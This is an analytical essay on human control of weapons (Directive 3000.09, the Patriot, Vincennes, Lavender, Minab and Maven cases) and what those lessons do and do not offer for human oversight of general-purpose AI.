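# Human oversight of weapons and of general-purpose AI: where the comparison fails and what carries over

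## Human control of weapons and human oversight of general-purpose AI

Human control of weapons is the rules and practices that armed forces use to keep people responsible for the use of force when software helps to find, choose or strike a target. Human oversight of AI, its civilian counterpart, is supervision of an AI system by people who can understand what it does and can correct, refuse or stop it. The military version has more than a decade of diplomacy, doctrine and argument behind it, so it is an obvious source of ideas for governing general-purpose AI. General-purpose AI means models and systems usable for many tasks, such as the models behind chatbots and agents (AI systems that use software tools to take a series of actions towards a goal).

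Human control of weapons depends on conditions that soldiers can mostly take for granted. Attacks are countable decisions, and there are usually few enough of them for people to review. The reviewer checks them against a body of law and belongs to a chain of command, and a state owns the weapon. Whether military rules are useful for a chatbot depends on how many of these conditions also hold for it.

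### The stages of a strike

A planned strike begins long before anyone fires. Suppose analysts suspect that a warehouse holds rockets. They gather drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals, then check whether the rockets are still there and who lives next door. A military lawyer advises on whether an attack would be lawful under international humanitarian law, which limits who and what may be attacked in war, and how. An officer with the necessary authority approves or refuses the strike. The crew carrying out an approved strike can still break it off if a bus pulls up outside. Afterwards, analysts compare images from before and after the strike to see what it destroyed and whom it hurt. The US military has a 230-page manual on target development alone. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) highlights the manual's warning that carelessness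 in target development can do the country strategic damage.

Software can be used at any of these points. Much of it is used at the start, where there is more material than people can look through. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 or earlier, applies computer vision to imagery. Ukraine's Delta system merges feeds from drones, commercial satellites and acoustic sensors with reports that civilians send through a chatbot, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

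Generative AI is now also used to rank targets. Developments Today's *AI in the Kill Chain* cites an anonymous official who says that staff give the system a list of possible targets and ask it to prioritize them, taking into account factors such as where aircraft are. According to the official, people then review the answer and take responsibility for acting on it. This kind of software is closely related to a civilian chatbot, and the two cases differ mostly in the institution around the software.

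US forces used AI in striking 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the 2026 war with Iran, according to a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, reported by Task & Purpose. US military leaders have said repeatedly that people still make the final decisions, but that does not establish how much those people can check at such a pace.

### Approving an action and supervising a system

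All the software described so far is decision support, which proposes or ranks targets, or summarises intelligence, for people who then decide. By contrast, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention", where "engage" means attack. The definition doesn't require learning or intelligence, so quite old machines can meet it. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the Israeli Harpy drone, which could find and destroy radar emitters by itself from the early 1990s, arguably does.

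People can oversee such machines in two ways, which differ in what happens when the person does nothing. Under prior approval, with a human "in the loop", an output takes effect only after a person has accepted it. Under supervision, with a human "on the loop", the system goes ahead unless somebody intervenes. If the operator falls asleep, an attack therefore goes ahead under supervision but not under prior approval. Supervision came in where approval was too slow. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) traces it to the air-defence systems that engineers began building in the 1960s, when low-flying anti-ship missiles threatened to arrive too quickly for people to react. Ship-mounted guns such as the American Phalanx have had fully automatic tracking and targeting since the late 1970s.

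The US categories draw roughly the same distinction. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon selects its own targets, but a person can intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The Department of Defense counts it as autonomous. The department uses "specific target group" to mean something like one particular formation of tanks, not every tank of a given model. Even so, an operator's approval can become outdated. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that scouts had seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is uncertain whether the operator's selection still applies to each of them.

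An outsider also cannot tell from the hardware what role the person plays. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but in 2023 its chief executive described a procedure in which the operator must make the final decision on every target. The drone could run as an autonomous weapon, but its users reportedly run it as a semi-autonomous one. How the Turkish Kargu-2 drone has been used is disputed. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used it to attack without human supervision. Its maker replied that an operator performs every mission in full, although Bode points out that it had earlier advertised an autonomous mode.

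### Two formulas for the human role

Diplomats and lawyers use two rival phrases to describe how much human involvement is enough. One is "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 brought into circulation in 2013. It refers to the degree and quality of control that people must keep over the use of force, and it became the favoured phrase of states that want binding limits in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, 42 states endorsed it in a joint statement in September 2025. The word "meaningful" excludes cases where an operator presses a button in response to a signal without knowing what the signal stands for, but there is no agreement on how much more it requires.

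The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This refers to judgment over force, whereas the other phrase refers to control, usually of a weapon. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a stretch of sea that holds only enemy warships has exercised judgment about using force there, even though nobody controls the individual shots. The United States also deliberately leaves the level of judgment open. In a 2016 statement that Just Security cites, the US mission to the United Nations explained that the right level depends on the setting in which the weapon operates. Critics can fairly answer that such a variable standard will seldom rule anything out.

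Allied wording falls between these positions. Britain's Ministry of Defence uses "appropriate human oversight" in one publication and "meaningful human control" in another, and NATO's principles pair appropriate judgment with "clear human responsibility". Bode warns that practice may be settling the matter while drafting continues. States have run highly automated air defences for decades, and what their operators do has become the accepted idea of sufficient control without much public discussion.

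### What Directive 3000.09 requires, and what it leaves out

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The department reissued it on 25 January 2023. One official called the new text "a clarification, not a major change", in an account on the website of DoD ManTech, the department's manufacturing technology programme.

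Most of its requirements apply before a weapon is used in combat. Developers must test the hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator for more input. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions off, and the armed services must certify that those operators have had the training. The Department of Defense's ethical principles, which are built into the text, also require AI capabilities to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested within those uses. That requirement is awkward to apply to general-purpose AI, which is sold as not being limited to a particular use.

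Autonomous weapons outside a few exempt classes need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sit on both panels. A weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change enough to fall outside the existing one. The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming materiel, and some non-lethal devices. The deputy secretary can also waive the whole review in cases of urgent military need.

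*Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) separates this policy review from two others that people often confuse with it. A legal review, which the department has carried out since 1974, determines whether forces could ever lawfully use the weapon. Test and evaluation establishes what the weapon can do. All three draw on much the same evidence.

The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. According to Just Security, its natural reading is that US forces do not currently have authority to deploy offensive, fully autonomous weapons. However, the text does not ban these weapons, and it provides a way to get permission for them. The directive is a precedent for requiring testing, training and senior approval, but not for requiring a human in the loop.

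The directive also excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided and manually guided munitions, mines, unexploded ordnance, and autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The last exclusion covers every civilian chatbot and probably a good deal of military software. If a weapon system ranks targets for its operator, the Department of Defense treats it as semi-autonomous and the directive applies. A stand-alone program that ranks targets for staff officers is harder to classify. To close this gap, CSIS would define an autonomous weapon as any agent, in a munition or in the software that commands one, that can select and engage targets without an operator. That definition would still miss a program that only recommends targets, however closely its users follow the recommendations.

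The text may soon change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. The memorandum calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and also for AI that is controllable, meaning that people can monitor its operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego's office (2026) published a letter asking how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire if the update shortened testing. The letter explicitly covered decision-support systems as well as weapons.

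No updated directive appears to have become public by early December 2026. Wood and Hamilton, writing on 23 September, after the deadline, still treated the existing senior review as current. On 2 December, Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported the milestones for a new command for drones and robotic systems, which did not include a new directive. This is weak evidence, and an unpublished version may exist. Meanwhile, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill that would write the existing 2023 policy into law, as Small Wars Journal (2026) reported. The committee that approved the bill stressed human judgment and responsibility but also urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI,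 Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

### How the idea reached civilian AI

The term "meaningful human control" spread from debates about weapons to other uses of AI. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned it into two design requirements, which they suggested would also suit self-driving cars. First, the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Second, its actions must be traceable to at least one person who properly understands it. A car with an alert driver can fail the second requirement if nobody has explained to the driver what the software cannot detect. Researchers in medicine have raised similar questions about surgical robots and diagnostic software. By the time European lawmakers wrote Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee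 high-risk AI systems, human oversight was being recommended for AI in general.

But civilian law on human oversight also had a separate origin. The EU's data protection regulation of 2016 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions that a machine makes alone. The concern there was fairness to the person affected, which is quite different from the concern about missiles. Discussions of "human control" tend to mix such concerns, but at least five of them should be kept separate because they give people different roles.

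Safety and precision is the most familiar aim of human control. If the aim is to reduce mistakes, people should be involved wherever measurement shows that they do so, and only there, so a reviewer who slows a missile defence system without catching any errors should be removed. If the aim is responsibility and accountability, somebody has to answer for the outcome. The institution has some freedom to choose who, provided that the assignment is clear and the person has enough information to form a justified belief. Accountability alone may require only a record of why the system decided as it did, with no person at the controls.

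An argument from morality and dignity is much stricter. If being killed by a machine's decision wrongs a person, a human must make the final decision to kill, even where the machine makes fewer errors. Arguments from democratic engagement and consent concern the people affected by a decision rather than the operator. A prisoner whose parole depends on a risk score needs to understand the score and be able to challenge it, and training the official who uses the score does not provide that. The last argument, from institutional stability, is that the visible presence of a person maintains public trust. A safety driver in an automated car may make pedestrians more willing to cross in front of it, even if the accident rate stays the same.

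A single person approving decisions will rarely serve all five purposes. A clerk who signs off 300 automated decisions a day gives the institution someone to blame and perhaps reassures the public a little, but adds little to safety and does nothing to help applicants object. The campaign against autonomous weapons relies heavily on an argument from dignity, which barely applies to a chatbot that drafts a cover letter. A rule that armed forces adopted to protect dignity may therefore serve no purpose in the civilian case.

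### Testing whether a military rule transfers

A rule for weapons can be applied to general-purpose AI, perhaps with changes, if the conditions it needed to work also hold for general-purpose AI. Otherwise, a civilian copy will have the same form as the rule but not the same effect.

The answer varies with the setting, and three settings differ enough to need separate treatment.

- **Consumer chat.** A member of the public asks a question, reads the answer and decides what to do with it. This person has no training as an overseer and no superior. The provider, the organisation that develops and supplies the system, can change or withdraw it for everyone at once, but its staff are not present in the conversation.
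- **Agents inside organisations.** A company or public body uses an agent in its own work, which makes it the deployer. It can limit what the agent has access to, keep logs and put a named employee in charge. Of the three settings this one looks most like a military unit.
- **Open-weight models.** The provider has published the model's parameters, so anyone can run or change it. The provider cannot see what people do with their copies and cannot call them back.

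The settings can overlap. For example, a hospital that builds an agent on an open-weight model has managers and logs like any other deployer, but no outside provider could switch the model off.

One requirement for weapons is that they complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask for further instructions. This works because someone sets the time and area before launch and the weapon can measure both. A similar requirement can apply to an AI agent, with permissions in place of a geographic area. If an accounts department uses an agent to chase unpaid invoices, a manager can limit it to forty named customers and one mailbox until Friday, with no power to grant refunds. Ordinary software outside the model can stop the agent when it reaches these limits. The control is imperfect, because an email to a permitted customer can still contain a baseless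 legal threat.

Consumer chat mostly fails to meet the condition. A user might ask about a headache, then about mixing two medicines, then about a quarrel with a sister. Nobody set limits on the conversation at the start, and the user may not want any. The provider can bar certain topics or cap the length of a session, but it sets those limits for millions of people at once, without knowing what a particular user intends. Whoever runs an open-weight model can impose the same limits that the accounts department does, or remove them, and the provider has no way of knowing which they did.

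## How well human approval has worked in targeting

Military rules are worth copying only if they work for the military. Armed forces seldom publish how they chose a target, so most of the evidence comes from accidents. An officer who refuses a bad target leaves nothing for investigators or journalists to find, so the accidents can't show how often human approval fails. But some of them do show who approved the attack, what that person could see, how long they had and at what point the mistake was made.

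### Patriot in 2003

Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both airmen. Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and launches interceptors at them.

The battery's own crew made the decision, under rules that allowed them to fire in self-defence. Britain's Ministry of Defence (2004) reported in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* that a symbol on their radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

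The crew could not have known how many earlier mistakes had led to that symbol. The Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, so a jet descending towards its base could match them. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used a simpler, unencrypted identification code, but nobody had loaded the codes into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring unit and had a poor picture of the airspace.

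The British inquiry also criticised the way Patriot crews learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". It concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if this crew had held their fire. US Central Command found that the crew had fired in line with existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). A requirement for human approval would not have prevented the launch, because people had approved it.

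Commanders then added a check, and it failed within weeks. Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the failure in *Patriot Wars*. Commanders wanted a "second look" before anything fired. They left batteries in automatic mode, in which Patriot fires unless somebody stops it, but put the launchers on standby so that none could fire until a person made it ready. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no missile to hit, the interceptor locked on to a nearby US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot.

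In this case the added human step was the weak point, because it worked only if the director remembered which mode the batteries were in. Hawley thinks the director either did not know or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered this unfair, because the board was judging the evidence with hindsight and the crews had done what they were trained to do.

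The Air Force then imposed a much stricter remedy, barring Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from its own controllers. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask, so the new rule largely ended Patriot's role in the war. By luck, no more missiles came. Approval by someone with a wider view of the airspace would probably have saved the Tornado, but requiring it during a real missile attack might have led to the deaths of the troops the battery was protecting.

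By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements during the invasion hit friendly aircraft. The other nine appear to have brought down Iraqi missiles, which is why the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, still called the system's performance a "substantial success", Fox News reported. The board also concluded that the system had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. It also blamed poor identification of friendly aircraft and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with that of other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* noted that the identification problem was "not exactly a surprise" to the board, which was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

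The board wanted people to have a greater role, but Hawley argues that people are very bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right and stepping in when it is wrong. For about 20 years, US rules had required "positive human control" over such systems, but nobody had clearly defined it, and in Hawley's experience it could mean little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

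### The Navy's different approach

Psychologists call the underlying problem automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it did not flag. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses Patriot as an example of the first error. It reports that in some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, where it can't fire without a person, and a person confirmed an attack on a track that the system had wrongly identified.

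Their study compares Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard air-defence system. The two have nearly the same settings, but the services use them differently. In both systems, operators can identify tracks by hand, let the system propose targets for them to attack, or let it fire by itself while they can still stop it. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. The Navy assigns several qualified sailors to identifying a track, which they can do by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. The Navy also warns in its training material that parts of the system may malfunction. Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation can use doctrine and training to instil automation bias in its crews or to counter it.

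But in 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had worked correctly and identified a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew were fighting Iranian boats and had warnings of an attack that weekend, and they reported a descending military aircraft. They had the right information and did not take it in, which is close to the opposite of automation bias.

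The contrast between the services is suggestive, but it rests on only a few accidents. Patriot crews were mainly waiting for ballistic missiles, which leave less time for discussion than aircraft do. The Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, so it is not evidence of how that crew had learned to treat the system. The scepticism taught in the manual also has limits. If time is short and an aircraft does not answer the identification query correctly, sailors are told to assume that it is an enemy, and a similar assumption contributed to the deaths of the Tornado's crew.

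### Lavender in Gaza

Air-defence crews have to decide quickly because something may be about to hit them. Someone choosing whom to bomb in an apartment building often has more time, at least in principle, so this should be an easier test of human approval.

In April 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that Israeli software called Lavender had marked people in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas and other armed groups during the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023. According to the report, which was based on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, Lavender was a decision-support system, and officers approved its suggestions before any strike. The outlet quoted one officer who spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to check that the target was a man. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, repeats the outlet's finding that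 officers often served as a "rubber stamp" for a system that was wrong in as many as 10% of cases.

If this account is right, what the officer checked mattered more than how long the check took. Checking that a target is male will catch the error when the software has marked a woman, but not when it has confused a male civilian with a fighter, however long the officer looks. To find that second mistake, the officer would have to see the evidence behind the marking, and 20 seconds isn't enough to read it.

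According to +972, the 10% figure came from inside the army. Intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, and after seeing the result, their superiors allowed officers to rely on the lists. That was arguably the real approval, since the superiors accepted an error rate of one in ten for everyone on the lists, and officers later applied that decision one name at a time.

The Israeli army denied this account, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The critical testimony is anonymous, and the figure of 20 seconds comes from one officer's description of their own work. Records of how long analysts took and how many names they rejected would do much to settle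 the matter, but the army has not published them.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, at least one Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Most of the dead were children, but counts of the total differ. In March, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported at least 168 dead, citing UN and Iranian officials. A UN mission later counted 157, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) gives a range of 150 to 175 across reports.

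The best-supported explanation is an outdated database entry. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Livingstone reported, from Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, that the school had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. US military databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), so the entry was probably about ten years out of date.

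An officer who checked the target against that database would have found it valid. So would a second officer or a lawyer relying on the same entry. Someone might have noticed the wall and the school on a recent satellite image, but only if they had the image and a reason to look at it closely.

US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. That left little time to examine any target closely. Former officials said the AI-supported systems had largely worked as programmed and the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

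The public does not know who approved the strike on the school, what they saw or how long they took. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. The US military has not officially accepted responsibility, although Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. His knowledge of the institution makes that a reasonable guess, but it is not evidence about this strike.

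The role of AI is also in dispute. The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, merges military data and helps staff to find and prepare targets. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site, according to EconoTimes. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not independently select or remove targets and that commanders decide on strikes. These statements could both be true, since software can recommend a target while a commander decides whether to strike it. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, so Maven's involvement does little to explain why this strike went wrong.

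Erfan's headline mentions only AI as a cause, but the article cites Bloomberg's investigation, in which officials involved in the unpublished review named flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and staffing cuts, as well as too much reliance on AI. Erfan adds that the cuts had gutted an office for protecting civilians and that staff had used the AI system for work that once took human analysts hours. If so, the software had replaced people who might have caught the old entry.

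The military responded mostly by changing what happens before approval. The Yeshiva World reported that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. Staff have more open-source information about civilian life around a target, and they follow stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

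These changes address the stage that failed, but they have two weaknesses. Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so a wrong entry stays wrong until a person fixes it. And a tool that flags suspicious targets may lead analysts to treat every unflagged target as safe, which is the second kind of automation bias. The Pentagon has not published results showing how often the new checks find or miss errors.

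### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, an intelligence report circulated across the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode in September in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. US forces prepared to intercept and board the ship. They called off the operation after officials found that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

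Keating notes that, according to CNN's sources, military planes were already in the air when the officials found out. One source said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and Central Command did not immediately comment. No public account explains how the analyst used the chatbot, who first doubted the report, or why.

The mistake occurred at the first stage, when an analyst was identifying some material. Everyone who later handled the report worked from its conclusion. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that a bad intelligence officer does not brief colleagues on the uncertainty in the data, or even ask where the data came from. Schneider said AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see where the information came from. A commander reading such a report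 may not learn that a chatbot contributed to it.

Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. This is plausible, but the published facts don't quite establish it, because they don't show whether the analyst ignored other evidence about the cargo or had nothing else to check the answer against.

The chatbot's output nearly led to an armed confrontation with China, but the requirements of Directive 3000.09 did not apply because the chatbot was not a weapon under the directive. This case resembles civilian use of general-purpose AI more closely than the other cases here, because an employee asked a chatbot a question and put the answer into a document, and the people who acted on the document had no part in that exchange.

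### Project Maven in Somalia

Individual accidents cannot show whether AI made targeting better or worse overall. Airwars, which records civilian harm from military action, attempted a broader comparison in *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026). According to the journalist Katrina Manson, US forces introduced Maven's computer vision to Somalia in December 2017. Airwars already had a database of alleged US strikes in the country since 2007, so it could compare the two years before Maven's introduction with the two years after.

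Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that the number of alleged strikes in Somalia rose from 64 before Maven to 153 afterwards, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of about 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The actual minimum death count was 79, or about 0.52 per strike. So roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect US forces carrying out more strikes, and about 19 reflect strikes killing more civilians on average. The second figure is uncertain because one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, so a few unreported incidents or a single very deadly attack could shift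 the comparison noticeably.

A larger difficulty is that other things changed at nearly the same time. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed an earlier requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants (The Intercept, 2020). Bot Mutiny, drawing on Shabibi's account, notes that the administration also let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes and used more private contractors.

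The timing also counts against Maven as the main cause. US strikes surged in April 2017, about eight months before the software arrived, according to Amnesty International research reported by SpaceWar. Amnesty counted 34 strikes in the rest of that year. If Airwars counted about as many, around half of its 64 "before" strikes took place under the looser rules. Its two periods therefore don't cleanly separate the old rules from the new ones, or the time before AI from the time after.

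The study's data show no sign of the fall in civilian harm that advocates of the technology had promised, but Shabibi does not claim to have proved that Maven caused the deaths. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, so nobody can compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not. Palantir replied that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but Bot Mutiny's summary of the reply includes no figures.

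The Somali record may be better evidence about human approval than about AI. People approved strikes throughout the four years, but in 2017 the rules changed on how sure they had to be and who was senior enough to decide. If the looser standard contributed to the additional deaths, as seems likely, then requiring a human to approve a strike matters much less than specifying what that human must first establish.

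Shabibi also describes a strike in Syria that shows why detection and identification need separate checks. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third. The survivor later said that they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim. Even if he was telling the truth, Maven correctly detected a vehicle. But detecting a vehicle does not establish who is in it, and the commander had to judge that during a raid about 300 metres away.

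### Would people have done better without AI?

Defenders of these systems can point out that people make the same kinds of mistake without AI. The crew of the Vincennes misread a correct display. Schneider had seen colleagues pass on unsupported intelligence long before chatbots existed. An analyst with a paper file could have had the same outdated entry for the school in Minab, and might have taken longer to discover the error.

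This is a good reply to anyone who blames each failure entirely on AI, but it doesn't show that AI left the risk unchanged. A wrong entry in a database does no harm until somebody acts on it. If staff can prepare 1,000 targets for a single day, they will act on more old entries and have less time to spend on each. A tool with the same error rate as a human analyst will produce more errors if it produces more targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that forces are using these systems primarily to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

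Defenders can also point out that somebody caught the error in time to stop the operation against the Chinese ship, so the episode was not a simple failure of human oversight. But preparing to board the ship left enough time to find the mistake. A missile strike on the same evidence might have been over before anyone asked about the chatbot. It is also not known how the officials found the error, so a routine check may have caught it or they may have been lucky.

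People have sometimes overruled a machine at the last moment with good results. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computerised warning of an American missile launch was false and did not alert his superiors. People who want a human in the loop often have someone like Petrov in mind. The officer in Minab, if there was one, had a harder job in one respect. Anyone would stop to question a warning of nuclear war because it is so rare and serious, but a routine-looking target on a list of 1,000 gives no such reason for doubt.

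### Approval at the last step and checks on the data

A person giving final approval can catch a problem that is visible at that moment, such as a bus pulling up outside the target. The Tornado might also have survived if the crew had waited a little longer before firing. But in Minab and in the case of the Chinese ship, decision-makers had received wrong information as settled fact. To catch the error, they needed an independent source and enough time to consult it.

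Checking the data earlier in the process works better against this kind of error. People can review a target database in the months before a war, without a minute-long deadline, and correcting one entry prevents every later strike that would have relied on the error. The same goes for narrowing a computer's definition of an enemy missile or loading the right identification codes. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI, similarly proposes certifying weapons before the government awards a contract, so that the military and Congress know where a system is reliable and under what conditions it will probably fail.

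Earlier checks would not have stopped the crew of the Vincennes from misreading a correct display. Even an accurate database cannot show who is inside a passing vehicle, because some facts exist only at the moment of attack. The evidence therefore favours keeping a person at the final step but giving them a smaller, better-defined job, such as confirming that the scene still matches the approved target. It gives little support to using human approval as a substitute for reliable data.

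Existing weapons rules don't fit this division of work very well. Directive 3000.09 does not cover an analyst's chatbot. According to Bot Mutiny, the definition under discussion at the United Nations would leave out Maven because it covers only a system that both selects and strikes a target. Yet two of the most serious recent errors began with an analyst's chatbot and a target database.

Armed forces could measure how much the final approver adds. They could record how often approvers reject a proposed target, why they reject it, and how often a later review finds that an approved target was wrong. They could also plant a few known errors in training exercises and count how many the approvers miss. This would show whether an approver who rejected none of 1,000 targets had an exceptionally good list or was not checking it.

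## A single attack compared with everyday use

Armed forces can count how often approvers reject a target because each target is a separate proposal that someone accepts or refuses. A civilian rule that requires a person to approve AI outputs assumes that those outputs can also be judged separately. This assumption mostly holds in war, partly because states wrote the law around single attacks.

### What the law calls an attack

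Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks in Article 49 as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Under Article 57, "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low. They must not launch an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. If it later becomes apparent that the target is civilian, the attack must be cancelled or suspended.

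These duties give an overseer something definite to supervise. Particular people have to check the target, and they have a period before the strike in which to do it. The person who may die is almost always someone other than the operator, so the operator's willingness to take risks doesn't make the strike acceptable. Nobody can undo the result, which is a good reason to check beforehand even if it causes delay.

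The duty to verify concerns a specific person or object. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives the example of mobile rocket launchers. They are lawful targets as a class, but a commander still has to find out whether the object on the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. Sari divides verification into four steps: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and confirming that this is the same object the weapon will hit. Judges have also looked at individual incidents. In the case of the Bosnian Serb commander Dragomir Milošević, the defence argued that attacks were lawful because of the character of the zones where they took place. The appeal judges rejected this argument and asked who the targets were in each incident.

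Autonomous weapons make attacks harder to count. Suppose a commander sends a drone to spend six hours searching a valley for rocket launchers, and it destroys three. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), opinions differ on whether this was one attack or three, and on whether the attacking began at take-off or when the drone found each launcher. The ICRC itself thinks there were three attacks and that all of them began when the commander activated the drone, because that was the last point at which a human could assess them. The commander must therefore judge in advance every strike the drone might make, anywhere in the valley and at any time in the six hours. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits on the targets and the surroundings.

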